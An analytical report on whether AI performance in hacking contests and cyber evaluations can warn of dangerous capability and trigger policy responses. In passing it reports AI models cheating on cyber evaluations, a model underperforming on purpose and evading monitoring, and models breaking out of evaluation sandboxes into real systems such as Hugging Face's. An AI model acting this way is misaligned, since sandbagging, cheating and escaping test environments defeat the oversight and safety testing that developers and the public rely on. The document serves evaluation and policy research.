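| Mar–Apr 2025 | Agents solve 19 of 20 puzzles at AI vs. Humans; Claude solves none in two expert contests | First success on the AI Security Institute's expert tasks | | |
| Jun–Sep 2025 | XBOW tops HackerOne's US leaderboard | Irregular's hard tier starts rising from near zero | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Extortion and espionage campaigns using Claude |
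| Oct–Nov 2025 | Best AI team solves 32 of 36 at NeuroGrid | Irregular's hard tier reaches about 60% | Claude Opus 4.5 | |
| Jan–Feb 2026 | Players notice a sudden improvement in AI | | Claude Opus 4.6 | |
| Apr 2026 | | First completion of The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, for selected users | |
| Jun–Jul 2026 | KAIST's agent comes 18th of 21 at Codegate | | GLM-5.2 (open-weight), GPT-5.6 Sol | |
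| Sep–Nov 2026 | | GPT-6.2 Astra completes Zero Energy in every run | GPT-6.2 Astra | Rise in AI-assisted attacks, according to the NCSC |

### What moved first in 2025

The best evidence that contests give earlier notice is AI vs. Humans, where agents did much better in March 2025 than the organisers had expected. Models' success rate on Irregular's hard tasks, which require combining several flaws or working out how undocumented software communicates, stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached about 60% by late autumn. Cybench scores also rose most sharply in the second half of the year. A warning based on the March result would have come at least three months before these gains.

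But the contest was much easier than Irregular's hard tier. At equal difficulty, neither contests nor fixed evaluations clearly gave earlier notice. Models had been improving on Irregular's easy and medium tasks since about mid-2024, so scores on fixed evaluations of moderate difficulty were rising before the contest. On hard puzzles, contests and fixed evaluations gave similar results. Claude solved nothing in its two expert contests in April 2025, and no model had completed any of the UK institute's expert tasks before that month. Later in 2025, GPT-5 came 25th in one of the year's hardest contests, ahead of 93% of the human competition, in roughly the period when scores on Irregular's hard tier were rising.

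An observer in March 2025 would also have had to pick the right contest, because the agents ranked far lower at Cyber Apocalypse a week later.

Irregular's series also has weaknesses. Each point averages the best models of the day, and the harnesses changed between points. The company attributes the late jump to a combination of better reasoning, training data and harnesses, so the series does not isolate progress in the models.

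Real attackers were using AI before results on the hard tests changed. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In mid-September it detected an espionage campaign, which it called GTG-1002 and disclosed in November. According to Irregular, the AI helped to explore networks, develop attacks and sort through data, while people chose the targets, checked the output and made the key decisions. The AI sometimes reported flaws that did not exist.

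AI vs. Humans came several months before either disclosure, but its agents solved puzzles alone, whereas the spies were skilled people who delegated work to an AI. No contest in March 2025 measured how much faster such a team could work. XBOW's rise on HackerOne was more like the espionage, since its agent worked with expert staff and attacked live targets, but it came only about three months before Anthropic detected the spies.

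### Simulated networks in 2026

The largest change of early 2026 appeared in The Last Ones, a test unlike any contest. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control, which the AI Security Institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It also succeeded 73% of the time on the institute's expert tasks.

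The institute counts the steps each model completes, so its results gave some notice of this before any model finished the range. By late March, it had published results for seven earlier models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview.

Counting only finished attacks would have hidden that progress. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each step and one failure ends the attempt, it completes all 32 steps only 3% of the time. At 96% per step, it finishes 27% of the time, and at 98%, 52%. Real steps are not equally hard, and agents can often retry, but a small gain in reliability can still turn almost certain failure into frequent success. A contest that awards only one flag, at the end of a long challenge, hides progress in the same way.

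The range soon became easier for AI models. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview doubled its predecessor's success rate and that GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts.

The AI Security Institute tried to make Zero Energy a lasting test. Every earlier range contained a weak route planted by its designers. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). It took five months to build, about as long as the institute now estimates it takes for AI's time horizon on hacking tasks to double.

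GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off for these tests. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

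Zero Energy therefore went from a 0% to a 100% success rate between one model and another. It is already saturated for the newest models, which differ on it only in speed and cost. By Constantin's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

A test with many targets of varied difficulty can measure improvement over a wider range. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. Neither solved any in the top tier, so the test can still measure further improvement. However, the difficulty labels look unreliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the challenges that Irregular had predicted would be easy, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard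 ones.

The public first learned how capable GPT-6 Astra might be from its developer, OpenAI. Before releasing the model, OpenAI announced that the preliminary test results were too strong to rule out its top category of cyber capability. At release, OpenAI said the model had reached that category.

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so high scores on fixed evaluations need the same checks as flags in a contest.

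### What novices could do

Contests rank people who already know how to hack, so they give little evidence of how much AI helps people who don't. The UK institute commissioned RAND to test this directly. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 157 people, half of whom could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants attempted three chains of challenges, and each chain made up a complete attack.

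AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain, and almost nobody completed the harder ones. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Half of the participants with AI access had requests refused.

This is weak evidence that AI didn't help. If each group had 40 novices and about half of them completed the chain, chance alone could produce a difference of up to about 22 percentage points, so a trial of that size could easily miss a real gain of 18 points.

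In a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of security, and stepped in only when a program hung. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that both novices and fairly technical people had failed to complete with the chatbots of 2025.

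The models in the later study were newer, and they worked as agents instead of answering questions in a chat window. The researchers also saw one model use what another had already done to a target, so some of the solving times may be too short.

Cheap public contests gave earlier notice than RAND's careful, expensive trial that the switch from chatbots to agents mattered. For example, the chat version of Claude made slow progress at picoCTF in March 2025. RAND's trial began six months later and still gave its participants chatbots.

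### Was 18th place at Codegate false reassurance?

Before Codegate's final on 23 and 24 July 2026, RAND had published its follow-up, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones. 유 still reported the view that AI could not match human strategy and judgement on complex problems. Someone who followed only contests would have read this more than three months after an AI first took over a whole simulated network.

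The rank and the range result are consistent. The Last Ones represents a small, weakly defended company, while Codegate's puzzles were meant for elite finalists, who came from eight countries (박, 2026, *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지*). An agent can fail at such hard puzzles and still break into a badly protected business, so the rank does not measure the danger to that business.

The rank may also reflect an older model. It is unclear which model KAIST's agent used, but Anthropic had made Mythos Preview available only to selected users. If the agent ran on an open-weight model, it was probably as capable as the best closed models released between December 2025 and March 2026. Codegate would then have measured AI capabilities from before the jump in April.

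The human teams' tools could explain just as much, since several finalists probably used agents, as many leading teams now do. If all 20 teams had an agent as good as KAIST's, plus expert players to guide it, we would expect the autonomous agent to come last, however capable it was. KAIST's agent beat three teams.

These two explanations could account for most of the gap between KAIST's agent and the leaders or for very little of it. The organisers could have learned more by entering a second agent with a known model. Claude Code running Opus 4.6 would have been a good choice, since RAND had just tested it.

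### Undefended and defended targets

The simulated networks may instead make AI look more dangerous than it is. The Last Ones has no defenders and lacks many common security tools, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. For these reasons, the AI Security Institute would not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

The test on Zero Energy only partly answered that question. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). It was also smaller than most company networks. A set-up mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, so the test was more like an attack by someone already inside the network than a break-in from outside.

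Defenders make a long attack much harder. If they had a 10% chance of noticing each step and stopping the attack there, only about 3% of 32-step attacks would succeed, even if the attacker never made a mistake. An attacker trying to stay hidden would also have to avoid conspicuous methods, but models may rely on those methods in tests that don't penalize detection.

Irregular's results support this concern. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws. On evasion, or avoiding detection, it rose from 51% to 52%. The three categories contain only 22 challenges in total, so the comparison is rough, but a model's score on undefended targets can evidently rise without the model getting better at staying hidden. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

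Sperisen and colleagues call for evaluations with active defenders, but note that they cost more and that their results depend on how good the defenders are. Attack-and-defence contests already have skilled opponents who react. If an autonomous agent earned its own placing in the DEF CON final, that would be evidence of how well it performs against such opponents, which puzzles and passive networks cannot provide.

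For poorly protected organisations, though, an undefended test is realistic enough. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. The contests and simulated networks gave relevant notice to anyone whose network has such weaknesses.

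### How much time would a warning leave?

Public reports were slow to show a wider increase in attacks. In September 2026, Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin reported much the same about exploitation (*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026).

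These reports can all be correct, because AI-assisted attacks can increase without raising the total if existing attackers switch to AI. Evidence from real attacks also arrives late, as an increase that began in September became public only in late November.

The NCSC found that attackers were using AI agents to exploit familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply. The agents were noisy enough to detect easily. The agency linked the rise in these attacks to freely available attack software combined with either cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

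The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore a rough guide to how much notice defenders get. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. It estimates the lag at four to seven months, based on two comparisons. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) gives a similar figure.

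Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, GLM-5.2 roughly matched it on short tasks in June, and the rise in attacks reported by the NCSC began in September. This suggests that attacks visibly increase about seven months after a closed model's release and about three months after a similar open-weight model appears. This is only one sequence, and the attackers may have used other models.

Waiting for the next contest shortens this warning time. If agents compete only in a yearly contest, a new closed model will wait six months on average for the next one. With a lag of four to seven months between the closed model and the matching open-weight model, the contest result would come anywhere from two months after the open-weight model to one month before it. With monthly contests, the average wait would be two weeks and the result would come three and a half to six and a half months before the open-weight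 model, provided that somebody entered the newest model each time. Attackers seemingly took three months to adopt GLM-5.2, and that delay would add to the warning time in either case.

The UK institute already works about that fast. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released it, and published the result on 1 December. If the usual lag holds, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. But the institute cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the larger jumps that began in April 2026, so matching it could take longer. Attackers who buy stolen or resold access to closed models may not need to wait for an open-weight model.

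## Should a contest result trigger a policy response?

AI developers have tried to decide in advance what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. Their main tool is the capability threshold, which combines a description of something a model might be able to do, tests for that ability, and measures to take if the model has it. A contest result could in principle serve as one of the tests.

### The current thresholds

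OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of hacking capability. A model reaches "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many heavily protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on heavily protected targets from only a general goal.

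OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and while it is still developing one that reaches Critical. The aim is to prevent "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

OpenAI doesn't decide whether a model has reached a capability level from a test score alone. For each automated test, it sets an "indicative threshold" beforehand, a score suggesting that a model may have reached the level. An internal advisory group reviews the results and can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached the level, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by experts. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

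OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed a model at Critical for the first time. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes some of the evidence. Company experts gave GPT-6 Astra a goal and a browser's source code, but no advice. It found previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack in 29 hours. That copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack. Irregular, which tested the model separately, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both findings can be right, because "hardened" covers a wide range of protection.

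In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic had already worried about the framework's cyber thresholds and objected that it gives no level of assurance for its safeguards. OpenAI is now revising the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) seems to have no separate threshold for hacking. The thresholds in version 3.4, in force since July, cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give much detail on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Even without a formal cyber threshold, the company limited access to Claude Mythos Preview.

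GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes these voluntary frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), both state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and, from January 2027, within 72 hours in New York. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out risk tiers for cyber offence and three other dangers. OpenAI (2026) says it explains how the company's practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

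A company that is legally required to publish a framework can presumably still choose most of the tests in it. A contest result would then have legal effect only if the company had included such a contest in its framework.

Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models. If the results stay secret, contests will keep the advantage that anyone can see who won.

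### How developers already use contest material

OpenAI and Anthropic test models on contest-style challenges. According to the summary page *Cybench*, for example, Anthropic runs 35 of that benchmark's 40 challenges, and both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored 100%. However, the two companies' thresholds do not appear to use contest rankings.

Rising scores on CTF challenges led OpenAI to change its policy. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI cited this rise in *Strengthening cyber resilience* and announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold. It first treated a released model as High in February 2026, about two months after the announcement. This is the closest precedent for a policy response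 to a contest result, and OpenAI responded by preparing before any model had crossed the threshold.

By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its internal CTF test because models had saturated it. The cyber section of Astra's system card cites public benchmarks, internal tests, expert assessments and Irregular's work, but no contest placing. OpenAI still uses CTF-style challenges in a new internal test, where Astra solved ten of 22 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved one.

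### Why "beats 90% of entrants" is a poor trigger

Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) announced that publicly available AI outperformed 93% of human experts in elite contests. They based this on GPT-5's 25th place in one contest, where it finished between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. GPT-5 also scored 27% on OpenAI's challenges, though the harnesses probably differed.

A rule that restricted any model above the 90th percentile would have restricted GPT-5, which OpenAI did not treat as High. That would have been a false alarm if OpenAI's judgement was right. The percentile can't be used to check that judgement, because it depends on who entered the contest, while the thresholds describe what a model can do to a target.

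Thresholds can also depend on how much a model helps an attacker. OpenAI counts a model as High if it can meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Measuring that help requires comparing what people achieve with and without the model. Suppose an agent can complete 40% of a set of attacks. In a contest, it would rank well below an expert who completes 90% alone, and that expert would gain little from using it. But a novice who completes 5% alone could complete eight times as many by handing the work to the agent, and the contest ranking would not show this gain.

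### How much a good placing changes the odds

Even a rough signal can be useful because it changes the estimated probability of a danger, and Bayes' rule gives the size of that change. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Before a contest, an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system is dangerous, meaning it could do serious damage to real organisations. The signal is finishing in the top 10% without human help, which the evaluator expects from 80% of dangerous systems and 30% of safe ones.

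Out of 100 such systems, 20 are dangerous and 16 of those give the signal. The other 80 are safe, but 24 of them give it too. So 40 systems give the signal, and 16 of the 40 are dangerous:

probability after the signal = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 40%

The signal doubles the probability that the system is dangerous, but the system is still more likely to be safe. If the signal doesn't appear, the probability falls to 4 in 60, or about 7%.

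A second good placing by the same agent would raise the probability from 40% to less than 64%. The 64% figure assumes that the two results are independent, but the agent would use the same model and harness in both contests, and its skill at puzzles would help it in both.

### When to act

Whether 40% is enough depends on what the response costs. A response is worthwhile if the expected loss it avoids is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm. The break-even point is:

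probability = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + loss avoided if the danger is real)

The table applies this to three responses, again with illustrative numbers. The loss avoided is net of what the response itself costs.

| Response | Cost if the system is safe | Loss avoided if it is dangerous | Worth doing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further testing | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Hacking abilities for vetted users only | 6 | 14 | 30% |
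| Delayed release | 30 | 20 | 60% |

At 40%, further testing and vetted access are both worthwhile, but a delay is not. Much weaker evidence can justify further testing because little is lost if the system turns out to be safe. Testing was already worthwhile at 20%, before the contest.

A contest result matters more for a system that nobody suspected of being dangerous. If an evaluator thinks an obscure agent has only a 5% chance of being dangerous, testing it isn't worthwhile. A place in the top 10% would raise that probability to 12%, which is enough to justify testing. Evaluators already test the major developers' models, so the most useful rule may be to give any unfamiliar system with a strong, verified placing a proper evaluation within weeks.

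The right-hand column depends on the size of the possible harm. If a delay would avoid a loss of 270 instead of 20, it would be worth doing above 10%, and the evaluator should have recommended it before the contest. People who expect catastrophic attacks and people who expect a nuisance can therefore agree on what a contest showed and still disagree on what to do.

OpenAI followed a similar sequence with Astra. In response to preliminary evidence, described in its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), the company tightened security, extended its monitoring and paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. It did not rate the model Critical until 1 September, after more testing.

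OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. As further precautions, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run for longer. The two-week pause followed a hacking evaluation in which an unreleased OpenAI model other than Astra broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause was not a response to Astra's test scores.

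Limits on release also harm people outside the company. OpenAI acknowledged that restricting Astra would prevent some agencies and businesses from using it to fix their own weaknesses (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). If the model had not been dangerous, the limits would have kept a useful tool from defenders without making anyone safer.

### How developers could game a trigger

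Companies can advertise a high rank, but a policy trigger would give some of them a reason to avoid one. If a high rank led to restrictions, a developer could skip the contest, enter an old model or give its agent a small budget. A developer with a harmless system might still want the publicity and train its agent for the event.

Each tactic makes the signal less informative. The table keeps the 20% starting probability and changes how often the signal appears.

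| Situation | Signal if dangerous | Signal if safe | Probability after a signal | Probability after no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gaming | 80% | 30% | 40% | 7% |
| Half of dangerous systems stay away or enter in a weak form | 40% | 30% | 25% | 18% |
| Training for the event doubles false alarms | 80% | 60% | 25% | 11% |

In both gamed cases, the probability ends up between 10% and 30% whatever the contest result. The evaluator would order only further testing either way, so the contest would not affect the decision.

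Training for a contest makes the result misleading only if it helps with just that organiser's puzzles. If the training improves an agent's hacking in general, the agent is more capable. It can be hard to tell the two cases apart from a score. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known browser flaws, but suspects that training data inflated the result. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI built a second set of tasks from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

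A model may also underperform on purpose. Astra could do this in tests without being caught when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, so a contest organiser can't be sure from an agent's logs that it was trying. OpenAI's framework suggests replacing a doubtful score with a cautious upper estimate. In its biology tests, the company does this by counting each refusal as a success, which raised one of Astra's scores from 63% to 90%. A contest organiser could likewise report a range of 50% to 75% for an agent that solved 20 of 40 challenges and refused ten, though counting refusals wouldn't help with an agent that pretended to try.

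Governments could require developers to enter the contests. That would address missing entries but not weak ones, and it would not reach criminals or developers in other countries.

A better reply is for an independent evaluator to run the models. Irregular did this with Astra, and the UK AI Security Institute does it with models from several companies. Because the institute tests so widely, it can compare developers. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* says the institute reported, after testing GPT-5.5, that recent gains were not limited to one family of models. An evaluator can choose the newest model, the harness and the budget. It also needs a version that doesn't refuse to hack, which only the developer can supply for a closed model. Developers are largely free to decide whether to supply one. OpenAI's framework provides for outside testing when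 the company thinks a release warrants it and when testing is "available and feasible". An evaluator can test open-weight models without the developer's permission.

### A contest series built for warning

Petrov and Volkov propose funding AI tracks at existing contests, which would be a modest step. They think popular tracks might eventually need little or no continuing support, but the results would still be hard to compare between events.

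A contest series would need more control to support policy decisions. Most of the features below are inferences from the weaknesses of past events and from how evaluators work, and few come from an existing proposal for contests.

| Feature | Purpose | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Secret challenges that organisers reuse | Link one event to the next | Inference from school and university exams |
| Paid human panel, part of it without AI | Give a stable baseline and measure how much AI helps | Inference from the Stanford and RAND studies |
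| One run with a fixed token budget and one without a cap | Separate better models from higher spending | Inference from the AI Security Institute's tests |
| Logs of every run | Confirm who or what found each flag | Xi and colleagues require them; publishing them is an inference |
| Defended targets | Show whether agents can avoid detection | Sperisen and colleagues, for evaluations in general |
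| Events every three months | Shorten the wait after a new model | Inference from how soon open-weight models catch up |

Xi and colleagues check that each flag follows from the steps in the log, and give no points for an unexplained jump to the right answer. ExploitGym, one of the benchmarks that OpenAI used for Astra, automates a similar check by having a second AI agent read the record to confirm that the first used the intended flaw and not a shortcut. If the targets were real software, the full logs would contain working attacks, so publishing them all would be a mistake. OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into. Organisers could give evaluators the full logs immediately and publish them after the software's makers had fixed the flaws.

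Organisers could publish a curve of success rate against budget instead of a single score. OpenAI reports ExploitGym results this way, showing how the success rate rises as the model uses more text. Readers can then see how often attacks succeed on a small budget and whether a larger one still helps.

The series would also need strong isolation, because AI attackers with an ordinary internet connection could cause the kind of harm the contests are supposed to warn about. When OpenAI later simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

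### The cost compared with fixed evaluations

The human panel would be the largest new expense. Lin and colleagues paid their professionals $2,000 each. At that rate, 60 people would cost $120,000 per event, or $480,000 a year for four events, not including pay for anyone who writes challenges or plays defender.

Organisers would randomly assign half the panel to work without AI. With 30 people in each group and about half of them solving a given challenge, chance could produce a gap of up to 25 percentage points, so the comparison would have to use averages over many challenges. Unaided people improve slowly, so organisers could run the AI-free group once a year and use the secret challenges to link its results to those of the other events. That would reduce the cost to $300,000.

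Testing AI agents is cheaper than testing people. At the $15 per task that the AI Security Institute paid for Claude Opus 4.6, ten attempts at each of 40 challenges would cost $6,000, and testing five models this way four times a year would cost $120,000. An evaluator who only wants to measure how fast AI is improving can use a secret set of tasks without human contestants.

Evaluators have to keep replacing fixed evaluations, though. Constantin reported that David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, said its agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, was new to OpenAI's system cards when Astra was tested on it. With four attempts per challenge, Astra solved 99.2%, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test has almost no room left to measure a better model.

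Contest organisers regularly write new challenges. As a compromise, an evaluator could buy a contest's challenges before the event and run the newest models on them in private, with fixed budgets and full logs. The contest would then take place as usual and provide human results at no extra cost, although many of the players would be using AI. The evaluator would need access to each model and a few thousand dollars to test it, but no developer would have to enter the contest.

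Neither private tests nor ordinary contests would show how much AI helps an unskilled attacker or how well an agent copes with defenders who react. A paid panel would be most worth its cost for measuring these two things, with some members attacking with and without AI and others defending.
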